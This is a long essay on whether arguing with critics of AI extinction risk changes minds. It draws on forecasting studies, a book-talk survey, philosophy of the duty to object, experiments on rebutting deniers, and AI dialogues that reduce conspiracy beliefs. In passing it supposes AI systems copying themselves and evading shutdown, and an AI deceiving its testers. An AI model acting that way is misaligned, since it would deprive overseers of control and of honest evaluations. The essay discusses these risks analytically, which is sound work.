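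Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Specialists were less accurate on green technology, for example. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real figure was $7.50. The institute also found no correlation between how accurate people were in the short run and how likely they thought any of the long-run disasters were. The sceptics have good reason to expect faster progress in AI than they did in 2022, but these results don't show that the specialists' estimate of extinction risk is better.

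### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and much more discussion. It used a method called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would bring them closer together. *Risk Analysis* published the study in December 2025.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons. The concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

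The sceptics first read Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, along with other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants also argued on an online forum between calls, and moderators stepped in a few times when the discussion became combative.

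| Group | Median hours spent | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% |

By the end, the most worried sceptic put the risk at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group put it at 2.4%, so the two groups still did not overlap. Five sceptics had raised their estimates and four had lowered them, while one other change only corrected a typing error. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates and none had raised them, but their reasons give little evidence that the sceptics persuaded them. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they were less worried because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. Only one cited a point that might have come up in the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

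Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main explanation. In a final survey, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. Concerned participants listed much the same points for the sceptics' side. The sceptics also described the concerned side's case well, mentioning the difficulty of alignment, the speed of progress and the pressure on companies to be careless.

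A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's argument left out one of its main points, that humanity's survival also requires many things to go right. Some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them, and being able to summarise an argument may not be the same as understanding why others find it convincing. But the sceptics still disagreed after 80 hours, and by then nobody could reasonably call them uninformed.

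The median sceptic's estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points, while the eleven concerned participants spent about 340 hours in total, if the median time was typical. That is little change for so much time if the goal is to win converts, though the concerned participants may have learned something themselves.

Scholars in other fields report more movement from adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of respondents said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. They rarely abandoned their original theory. One said that the studies in their collaboration had shown when each collaborator's intuition held. The participants in the AI project had no new experiments to learn from, only each other's arguments and forecasts.

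### What the sceptics' resistance is evidence of

Readers on the forum disagreed about what to conclude. One thought that if an argument fails to move smart people chosen for their forecasting record, that is an extremely strong sign that it isn't good enough, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. The same reader suspected that safety researchers have more trouble giving up their view than superforecasters do, since the researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster who raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 2% would lose very little.

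Another reader replied that people worried about AI risk need long arguments because they have to explain why the future will break with the past, while sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened. The first reader accepted this explanation but thought the problem remained, since a position that is hard to argue for is usually less likely to be true.

The sceptics' resistance is weaker evidence because Rosenberg and colleagues chose them for their scepticism. Anyone the tournament had persuaded that the risk was above 1% could not join the sceptical group. The study shows that some careful people remain unconvinced after hearing the case at length, as Trötzmüller's interviews also suggested, but not how many sceptics would. Safety researchers also hardly changed their minds, so if the superforecasters' resistance counts against the community's arguments, the researchers'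 resistance counts against the sceptics' arguments too.

Eight weeks of discussion did not remove the deeper differences between the groups. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants were thinking of the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps. Another such argument is unlikely to persuade someone who distrusts that kind of argument in general.

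The sceptics and the concerned participants were closer together on some questions that matter for policy. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very miserable over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Several sceptics found their own estimates for this century alarming. One wrote that a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response, because both were "too damn high". The community could work with that person on policy without first settling which number is right.

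### What a crux measured

A crux in this project had to be a question that would have an answer in the near future, usually by 2030. Participants estimated the chance of each answer and how likely they would think a catastrophe was if they knew the answer was yes. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how likely participants should think a catastrophe was if the answer was no.

In one of their examples, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and in that case she would raise her estimate to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15.7% if no AI does this, because

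0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

This is a fairly good crux for Alice because either answer is quite possible and both would change her estimate. A question is a poor crux by this measure if one answer would change her estimate enormously but is almost certainly wrong, since she expects to learn little from finding out.

Rosenberg and colleagues called this the value of information. They also calculated how much an answer was likely to narrow the gap between two people, which they called the value of discrimination. Both measures use a logarithmic scale, on which a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than one from 15% to 18%.

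Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. Everyone spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. The best question for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. For one typical pair, whom Rosenberg and colleagues called Blake and Yael, the estimates of catastrophe were:

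| Answer | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Yes | 0.2% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| No | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would widen the gap between Yael and Blake, since Yael would become more worried and Blake would stay almost exactly as worried as before. But together they thought a no was more likely, and Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap on average, a little over one percentage point. So the best crux narrows the disagreement mainly if the dangerous abilities do *not* appear. Members of the community who hope a test like this will win over the sceptics should be ready to become less worried themselves if it finds nothing.

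The 5% is also weaker evidence about the sceptics' open-mindedness than it seems. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or above, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already averages out to 0.1%. Very confident people must therefore expect to stay roughly where they are, however open-minded they are. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if METR found the abilities, but saw only a 1% chance of that.

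For each side, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the median superforecaster came to see at least a 5% chance of extinction, the median sceptic would move to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic would not move. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only when they have learned something important. This suggests that one convinced superforecaster might do more to persuade the others than another safety researcher could.

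### Newcomers at a book talk

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that the founders of Mechanize had found hard to answer. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

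Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked attendees before and after the event for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. Of those, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them, and 54 did not change them. The results depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

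| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One further person had heard nothing. The event took about an hour of Soares's time, excluding travel and preparation, or roughly two minutes for each person who raised their estimate. Eight weeks of discussion with sceptics produced far fewer such changes for the time spent. The short readings that Field gave to machine learning experts had no clear effect, though those experts knew much more about AI than most newcomers do.

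There are reasons not to expect the same result elsewhere. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their average estimate was already about 50% before it began, far above the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Those who knew little about the arguments started with about the same estimates as everyone else, so Soares was mostly making worried people more worried. An audience that thought the idea ridiculous might have reacted differently.

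The study also had no control group, so any change in answers could have come from the arguments or from spending an hour in a room where a speaker and many listeners take extinction seriously. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers, although the poll was anonymous. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If they were less impressed than those who answered both, the results overstate the effect. Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, and Kestin had run the conversation.

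Nobody polled the audience again a week or a year later. The people with little familiarity also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after roughly an hour of argument. Someone who changes their mind that quickly may change it back after a good opposing talk by Matthew Barnett. Giving a higher number in a poll is also a much smaller step than joining the community or voting differently, and the invented rate of one newcomer in 20 was for people who join.

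Only two of the ten experts changed their views, so very little follows from their figures. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the argument that a language model trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. If so, a fair discussion with well-informed people will sometimes reduce their concern. The community should accept that if it wants accurate estimates, but it should not count on these discussions to win recruits.

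### The audience nobody tested

None of these studies tests committed but uninformed critics of AI risk, who are the subject of this report. The sceptics in the 2023 project were committed, but they knew the case well by the end. Most of the Harvard audience had no settled objection to the idea. The tournament may have included some uninformed critics, if Alexander was right, but it covered many dangers besides AI, and the published results don't separate people by what they knew at the start.

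An uninformed critic's response might not fall between a newcomer's and an informed dissenter's. A person who has publicly called the danger nonsense has a reputation to protect, which may make them harder to persuade than a superforecaster, who gets credit for changing a forecast when the evidence changes. But someone who dismissed the danger because of a simple misunderstanding may need only a short explanation. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* gives some reason for hope, since tailored conversations about the evidence have durably weakened even beliefs that many people thought immune to evidence.

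Researchers could test directly, without much difficulty, whether engagement changes uninformed critics' minds. They could find people who reject the extinction claim, quiz them briefly on the main arguments, and select those who do badly. They could then randomly assign half to a conversation about AI risk and half to a conversation about something else, and ask everyone three months later whether they still reject the claim. Until someone does this, neither the community nor the people who consider engagement a waste of time will have a good estimate of how many hours it takes to persuade an uninformed critic.

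### Whether events persuade more than arguments

The sceptics in the 2023 project said they would respond to demonstrations more than to theory. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what would alarm them, even if they thought it unlikely. If AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic would see a 1.3% chance of catastrophe, 13 times the original estimate. The finding from METR would have raised it to 1%. Even after AI had killed many people, the median sceptic would still think a catastrophe about 15 times less likely than the median concerned participant did at the end of the project. The sceptics were predicting their own reactions, though, and people who lived through such events might react more strongly.

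Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, is a recent example of someone who changed their mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published on 13 November, Patel wrote that earlier in the year superintelligence had seemed at least the better part of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel was not new to the subject. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel recalls having argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

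Patel credits AI's progress in mathematics and other subjects where people can check the answers, and three months of debating the question on and off the podcast. The progress gave the debates new material, and the debates may have helped Patel see what progress in mathematics meant for AI research. Patel's account doesn't show how much each contributed.

Patel's change of mind was about how soon powerful AI will arrive, which is a different question from whether it will kill everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues had asked both groups what they would think if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. The median concerned participant would be slightly less worried if it did. People can therefore take progress in mathematics as evidence that AI is moving fast without concluding that it is dangerous.

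The sceptics' position still depends partly on how fast they expect AI to advance. Their median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group, and one sceptic said the risk would look substantially different over the next few centuries. A sceptic who came to expect that displacement within decades would have to expect some of those later dangers this century.

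Other people changed their forecasts in the same month as Patel. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes many people reconsidering how soon powerful AI will come in response to a report by METR. METR had spent three months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remained. METR's staff did research that the field needed anyway, and others read it and drew their own conclusions, so the staff did not have to argue with each person separately.

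For this kind of research, direct work and engagement partly overlap. Suppose, with invented figures, that an hour of theoretical work lowers the risk by 1.0 in a billion and convinces nobody. An hour spent testing whether a model can avoid being shut down might lower it by 0.7 in a billion through what researchers learn and by another 0.5 through the people it convinces. The test would then be the better use of the hour, with a total reduction of 1.2 in a billion, despite its lower technical value. Cotton-Barratt's advice to favour projects that visibly achieve something follows the same logic.

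However, people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. One sceptic in the 2023 project, called James in the published study, gave several reasons why even a positive finding from METR need not lead to disaster. For example, the abilities might be very weak, and people would probably respond with better safeguards. Some concerned participants thought the same finding would make them less worried, because it would mean that testers had caught the problem in time. Barnett and his co-founders likewise saw human behaviour in what Yudkowsky and Soares took to be evidence of alien drives. Someone therefore still has to explain what a demonstration means and answer people who interpret it differently.

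Researchers who choose experiments for their effect on an audience may also learn less from them. A dramatic demonstration that works only under contrived conditions gives sceptics a good reason to distrust the next one. It would help to agree beforehand with some sceptics on the test and on which result would count for each side, as Rosenberg and colleagues tried to do.

The most convincing events may come too late to act on, but a laboratory test can provide some of the same evidence in time.

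People who still disagree about the probabilities can agree about what to do. Ege Erdil, one of Mechanize's founders, and Daniel Kokotajlo met in November 2026 for what the host had expected to be a debate. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they agreed on much more than expected. Erdil put the chance that an explosion in AI ability would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Both thought either figure was high enough for civilisation to need a serious plan.

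## Answering weak objections in front of an audience

Anyone who answers a critic in public is also speaking to an audience, as Erdil and Kokotajlo were. Suppose 1,000 people read a thread in which a critic has posted a weak objection. A reply that persuades one reader in 200 wins over five readers, while a 1 in 50 chance of persuading the critic adds only 0.02 of a person on average. A clumsy reply that puts off one reader in 200 loses five. These numbers are invented, but in both cases the critic hardly affects the total. The forum post *“Rationalist Discourse” Is Like “Physicist Motors”* likewise argues that debate mostly benefits third parties who have not yet settled on a conclusion.

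### Whether anyone has a duty to reply

In *The Duty to Object*, Lackey (2018) argues that people have a duty to object to false or unwarranted claims, such as an accusation of plagiarism that rests on a rumour. The objection only has to aim at correcting the record, so it can be worth making even if the speaker is certain not to accept it. But people don't have to object every time, since that would take up most of their waking hours. Lackey compares this duty to the duty of charity, which requires people to give sometimes but not to everyone who asks.

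The duty to answer a weak objection is weaker when someone else has already answered it. If someone at a party says a restaurant closes at eleven, and another guest replies that it was open until midnight last night, you don't need to add anything. You have more reason to speak if everybody stays silent. A paediatrician also has a stronger duty than most people to defend vaccines, because listeners are more likely to believe an expert.

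The first point suits a community that is short of time, because one good answer lets everyone else keep working. The second is less convenient, because it puts the strongest duty on senior researchers, who have the least time. They can partly meet that duty by writing one answer that others link to.

Johnson (2018), in *Just Say 'No'*, argues that the duty to voice disagreement can come from inquiry itself, even where nothing moral is at stake. Cardiff University's *Speak Up!* (2018) gives the example of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book which claimed that genes partly explain differences in average IQ scores between races. Fifty-two people signed a newspaper editorial defending the book's authors, and some of them later said in interviews that they had never believed its science. On this account, they should have voiced their disagreement because they were taking part in the same inquiry. A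 bus passenger who overhears a stranger's opinion about television has no such duty. Many critics in comment threads are more like the stranger than like a colleague, although some readers may be trying to find something out.

*Engaging Opponents and the Duty to Object* (2021) separates the duty to object from the duty to engage with opponents, and suggests that the second is limited at best. One sentence and a link may therefore be enough, and the community can leave the critic's later messages unanswered. Critics have a duty to object too, since anyone who thinks the community's claims are unwarranted has the same reason to say so. But Lackey points out in *Silence and Objecting* that objecting is a luxury for many people, because it depends on power they may not have. The people who thanked Cremer and Kemp only in private may have been in this position.

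### Fantl's case for refusing

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl argues that people sometimes shouldn't engage with an argument even if they are qualified and have plenty of time. For Fantl, engaging open-mindedly means being willing to lose confidence if you spend significant time on an argument, find every step compelling and can't find a flaw. Most people would not do this for a trick proof that 1 equals 0, because they know it is misleading even if they can't say where it goes wrong. Fantl thinks you can also know that an argument about politics, religion or science is misleading without being able to find the flaw, and that you shouldn't be willing to lose confidence because of an argument you know is misleading.

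Fantl also sees problems with engaging closed-mindedly. Pretending that you might be persuaded deceives the other person, while admitting that nothing they say will move you may make the conversation demeaning or ineffective. Either way, you may give their view credibility. So in many situations it is better not to engage. Exceptions include calling out demeaning speech, standing in solidarity with marginalised people, and correcting errors that are easy to correct.

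This argument gives the community little support for ignoring weak objections, because it applies only to people who know that the objection is misleading. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% doesn't know that a critic who predicts no catastrophe is wrong. They may well know that a particular argument, such as the one about calculators, is bad. But they can correct that error in a sentence, so it falls under one of Fantl's exceptions.

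Fantl also gives amateurs more leeway than experts to dismiss arguments they can't fault. People who can't assess a technical argument shouldn't be surprised when they find no flaw in it, so they can reasonably keep what they already know. An uninformed critic could use this to dismiss a difficult paper on AI risk, provided the critic already knew there was no danger. A safety researcher who understands a technical objection but can't find the flaw has less excuse for dismissing it.

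### How a reply can harm onlookers

In *On the Perils of Engaging*, Aird (2025) says philosophers have neglected the harm to people who watch such arguments. Aird imagines a dinner at which one colleague calls climate change a hoax and another, who knows this is false, argues back. The argument has three possible outcomes.

In the worst case, the climate denier is well prepared and seems to win the argument. Neither person changes their mind, so most of the damage is to the other guests. Some may stop believing in climate change, and undecided guests have a reason to side with the denier.

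A draw is also bad. Aird imagines twenty onlookers, of whom fourteen accept climate change, three are unsure and three deny it. If the arguments undermine the reasons that half the people on each side have for their belief, seven lose a well-founded true belief and only one or two lose a false one. Draws are probably common too. Aird cites a study in which about 71% of arguments on Facebook ended without agreement.

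Even winning a serious argument can mislead the audience by making a settled question look open. Someone who hears two physics enthusiasts arguing about whether light needs a medium called the ether may not realise that physicists rejected the idea long ago. Tobacco companies benefited from the same effect because they only needed to create doubt.

Aird gives engagement an expected value of −5.2, or −0.63 on very optimistic assumptions, and admits that the numbers are somewhat arbitrary. Even if they were accurate, they would justify silence only if silence did less harm, and silence can do harm by making it look as if nobody has an answer. Aird accepts this about social media, where false claims would attract only agreement if everyone who knew better scrolled past. But replying there can spread the claim to more people, and the person who posted it can ignore the reply without seeming to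 lose.

The argument about draws depends on what onlookers believe at the start. On climate change most of them are right, so a draw moves more people away from the truth than towards it. Suppose that three of twenty onlookers accept that AI could cause extinction, three are unsure and fourteen reject the idea. A draw that unsettles half of each side makes one or two of the community's supporters and seven of its opponents less certain. So by Aird's reasoning, a draw helps the community in front of a sceptical audience but hurts it at its own conferences.

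The worry that debate will make a question look open is also weaker for AI, because specialists do disagree about the risk of extinction. An onlooker who concludes that the question is unsettled is right. But a debate on a narrower question, such as whether any AI researchers take the risk seriously, would mislead people, because surveys already show that some do.

Aird suggests having the conversation in private, where there are no onlookers to harm. This is good advice for someone who expects to lose, and it lets an uninformed critic back down without embarrassment. But it doesn't help people who have already seen the objection. The article also excludes exchanges between scientific experts and lay people, so its conclusions apply better to an ordinary member of the community arguing over dinner than to a safety researcher answering the public.

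### Experiments on silence and rebuttal

Two psychologists at the University of Erfurt in Germany tested how leaving a science denier unanswered affects an audience. In six online experiments, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019, 1,773 people read or listened to an interview with someone who denied a scientific finding, about vaccination in five experiments and climate change in one. After the denier spoke, an advocate for science corrected the facts, exposed the denier's rhetorical technique, did both, or did not appear. The psychologists assigned participants to these four conditions at random.

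In one script, the denier says nobody should have to take a vaccine unless it is 100% safe. The advocate corrects the facts by explaining how laboratories test each batch and saying the disease is far more dangerous than the vaccine. The advocate exposes the technique by saying the denier is demanding the impossible, because no medical product, not even aspirin, is completely safe.

Participants stated their attitude to vaccination or climate action, and their intention to act, before and after the debate. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

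| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| After the debate, compared with before | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| An advocate replied, compared with no reply | +0.49 | +0.57 |
| The advocate corrected the facts, compared with not doing so | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| The advocate exposed the technique, compared with not doing so | +0.31 | +0.31 |

Silence was the worst response to a vaccine denier. Correcting the denier's claims and also exposing the techniques behind them was not detectably better than doing only one. Rebuttals showed no sign of backfiring, even among American conservatives or people who distrusted vaccines, and in exploratory analyses the people most vulnerable to the denier tended to benefit most. Preparing a rebuttal need not take long, because the psychologists found that most arguments against vaccination fall into five topics and use five techniques. An advocate can handle most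 of them by learning five answers, one for each topic or one for each technique.

These results also support part of Aird's warning. Replies from an advocate reduced the damage, but in five of the six experiments audiences still usually ended up less favourable to the scientific position than they had started. The psychologists therefore thought that an advocate should refuse to appear if refusing would cancel the debate. So someone should answer if the audience will hear the objection anyway, but organising an event to answer it may do more harm than good.

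The advocates in these experiments also had well-written scripts, so nobody tested what happens when the advocate loses. The psychologists measured opinions immediately after the debate and did not check whether people later got vaccinated. A later paper by the same two researchers and another colleague, *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020), examines how to counter the false balance created when journalists give deniers and scientists equal space. In meta-analyses, corrections have reliable but usually modest effects, which often shrink or vanish among committed believers.

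Exposing a critic's technique is riskier in an argument about AI. A safety researcher can accuse a critic of demanding impossible proof, but the critic can, as Barnett and his co-founders did, accuse the researcher of making claims that no evidence could refute. The audience then hears two accusations and learns little about AI. Correcting a factual mistake is safer if the facts are clear.

### Baum's proposals, and what counts as misinformation

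Yampolskiy wanted to counter scepticism with measures from Seth Baum's paper in *AI and the Singularity* (2018). The paper proposes five ways to prevent misinformation about superintelligence and four ways to correct it.

| Prevention | Correction |
|---|---|
| Educate prominent voices | Build expert consensus and tell people about it |
| Make misinformation costly to a person's reputation | Address people's motives for believing it |
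| Organise against companies that spread it | Warn people before they encounter it |
| Steer the media towards constructive debates | Explain in detail what is wrong and why |
| Establish legal requirements | |

Baum prefers preventing misinformation to correcting it because false information is hard to remove once someone has learned it. In one kind of experiment, people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire and then learned that there had been none. They could repeat the correction, but they still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story. The proposals for prevention are more speculative, though, because researchers have studied correction much more.

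Some of the proposals suit uninformed critics. Baum compares AI researchers who don't work on superintelligence with television weather forecasters. Both get questions about a subject close to their own, and several projects have taught forecasters climate science so that they can pass it on. Baum also suggests that engaging prominent people who haven't made up their minds may be more productive than engaging those already spreading misinformation, which agrees with the earlier comparison of newcomers and critics. People may also listen better if the reply first acknowledges what they value. A safety researcher could say that an AI engineer's work is useful before explaining why later systems might be dangerous.

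Punishing people by damaging their reputations is harder to defend. Baum cites an experiment in which American state legislators made fewer false statements after receiving letters about the harm fact-checkers could do to their reputations. He suggests spreading the message that the psychologist Steven Pinker, author of *Enlightenment Now*, is unenlightened about AI. But he warns that such criticism can damage relationships with people who may be building superintelligence, and that professional contrarians may enjoy it. He also considers legal requirements poorly suited to this subject, partly because courts are slow. The American government's case against the tobacco companies lasted from 1999 to 2009.

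A more basic objection is that people can call a claim misinformation only if they know it is false. Baum acknowledges that experts agree on little about superintelligence and that it is often hard to judge whether a claim is false. Nick Bostrom worried that an AI could trick its testers into thinking it was safe, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expected people to notice a dangerous system before it became capable of deceiving them. Baum says that at most one of them can be right about any given system, so the other view would count as misinformation. The term is therefore nearly useless during a dispute, because people can't tell which claims it covers until the dispute is over.

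Calling a critic "uninformed" is easier to justify when people can check the critic's claim. Pinker said that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects, but a survey at the time had found 45. Someone can correct that error without taking a position on whether AI will kill everyone.

False claims can also make people too afraid. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in its summary of *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, points out that misinformation could prevent people from building a superintelligence that would have averted some other catastrophe. A community that corrects only errors that reduce concern will therefore miss some harmful ones, and onlookers may notice.

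### What AI does to the price of a reply

A reply written for one person used to take an expert's time. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported two experiments in which an AI system argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. According to the summary in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), brief dialogues with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in those theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

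The dialogues might have worked because people trusted a machine to be neutral, enjoyed a patient listener, or gave in to the volume of text. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two new experiments with 2,193 American adults that tested such explanations by removing the possible causes one at a time.

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. An AI system condensed this into a statement, and the participant rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the AI. The analysis included only people whose first rating was 50 or above, and the average first rating was above 80. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4.

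| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Researchers presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rated their belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
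| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version, in which the AI still said that the theory was false but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, was clearly worse than the standard dialogue. The AI made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation in that version, compared with about 13 in the others. Short replies used about half as many words as the standard ones, with no detectable difference in effect. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so some of the other features may matter a little.

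The second experiment had 903 participants and used a newer model, GPT-5.2. It compared the full dialogue with a single message written for each participant, and with a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

| What the participant received | Average fall in belief (points) | Moved from above 50 to below it |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| One tailored message | 11.8 | 16.8% |
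| Unrelated conversation | 1.4 | 1.5% |

Compared with the unrelated conversation, the single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%), so the dialogue probably adds something. Even after a full dialogue, more than three-quarters of the participants who began above 50 did not drop below it. People who had already heard many counterarguments changed their views about as much as others did, while those who had found earlier counterarguments weak changed theirs less.

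AI drafting weakens the claim that weak objections take too long to answer. Suppose an AI drafts replies to the forty objections the researcher faces, and the researcher spends three minutes checking each reply instead of twelve minutes writing it. All forty then take two hours instead of eight, which leaves six for the technical problem. If a weak objection takes ten minutes to write, checking the reply takes less time than writing the objection, which reverses the imbalance in Brandolini's remark. The researcher still has to check the replies, because a false statement in a public reply would give onlookers a good reason to distrust the rest.

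However, critics have the same tools. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) notes that generative AI has also made misinformation cheaper to produce, and that a correction does nothing for someone who never sees it. The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were shown the reply on their screens, whereas a critic in a comment thread can ignore it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* attributes much of the success of community notes on the social network X to their placing context directly beside viral claims, where readers don't have to look for it. A community that wants to reach onlookers should likewise put its answer next to the objection.

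The participants also talked to the AI alone, so the experiments show how a tailored message affects the person who holds the belief, but not how it affects people watching. An answer that fits one person's reasons may fit the audience less well.

### From past conspiracies to future disasters

The AI in these experiments could often cite facts about things that had already happened. If someone thought the moon landings were fake because the flag seemed to wave, the AI could explain that a rod along the top held the flag out. There is no such fact about whether a future superintelligence will share human goals. The researchers also removed facts and reasoning together, so their results don't show how well reasoning would work with few facts. The lack of real examples could matter a great deal to people who distrust theory, as the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project did.

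Persuasion is also harder to judge on an open question. When people become less sure that the moon landings were fake, their beliefs become more accurate, but when an AI persuades someone that extinction is more likely, nobody can yet check whether the new estimate is better. A well-informed critic could use the same kind of system to argue the opposite, and might persuade as many people.

Some evidence suggests the method works beyond conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues cite experiments on the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in which AI canvassers became much less persuasive without factual claims. In another study, on British political issues, the most effective strategy was telling an AI to use a lot of facts and evidence. Political questions often have no settled answer, so people can respond to facts even when facts alone don't decide the matter. But voters can examine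 a candidate's record, and no such record exists for a machine that hasn't been built yet.

The results should transfer best to weak objections that contain a factual mistake. If a critic says that no AI system has ever pursued a goal its developers didn't intend, someone can reply by describing the agent that ignored the coin and went to where the coin used to be. If the critic accepts that example but doubts that a far more capable system would make a similar mistake, the disagreement is about a forecast, which the example can't settle.

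## How evolution, climate, AIDS and vaccine scientists decided whether to debate

Biologists, climate scientists and doctors can answer most of their critics with established facts, which nobody can yet do about a superintelligence. They have also had decades to try different policies on debating critics. Some refused every debate, some debated only under certain conditions, and one president seated scientists and their opponents on the same official panel. Each field changed for other reasons too, so these policies explain only part of what followed.

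### Creationists on the debating stage

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould held that scientists lose to creationists by agreeing to debate them. The biologist Richard Dawkins repeated the argument in an interview reported in The Christian Post's *Richard Dawkins Explains Why He Doesn't Debate Young Earth Creationists*. According to Dawkins, young-Earth creationists, who believe that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, want "the oxygen of respectability", and appearing beside a real scientist gives it to them however the debate goes. *Geoscientist*, a magazine for geologists, adopted the same policy. *Fighting the fight, or slaying the slain* (Nield, 2008) explains that a public debate would lend credibility to the creationists and to the idea that there is anything to debate.

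Eugenie Scott, who directed the National Center for Science Education (NCSE) in the United States from 1986 to 2014, had more practical reasons. Scott (1994), in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, compares debates with creationists to exhibition games by the Harlem Globetrotters, a basketball team whose opponents are there to look foolish. Creationists usually issue the invitation, often hold the event in a religious setting, and bring supporters by the busload. The scientist may make a few good points, but hardly anyone in the audience came to hear them.

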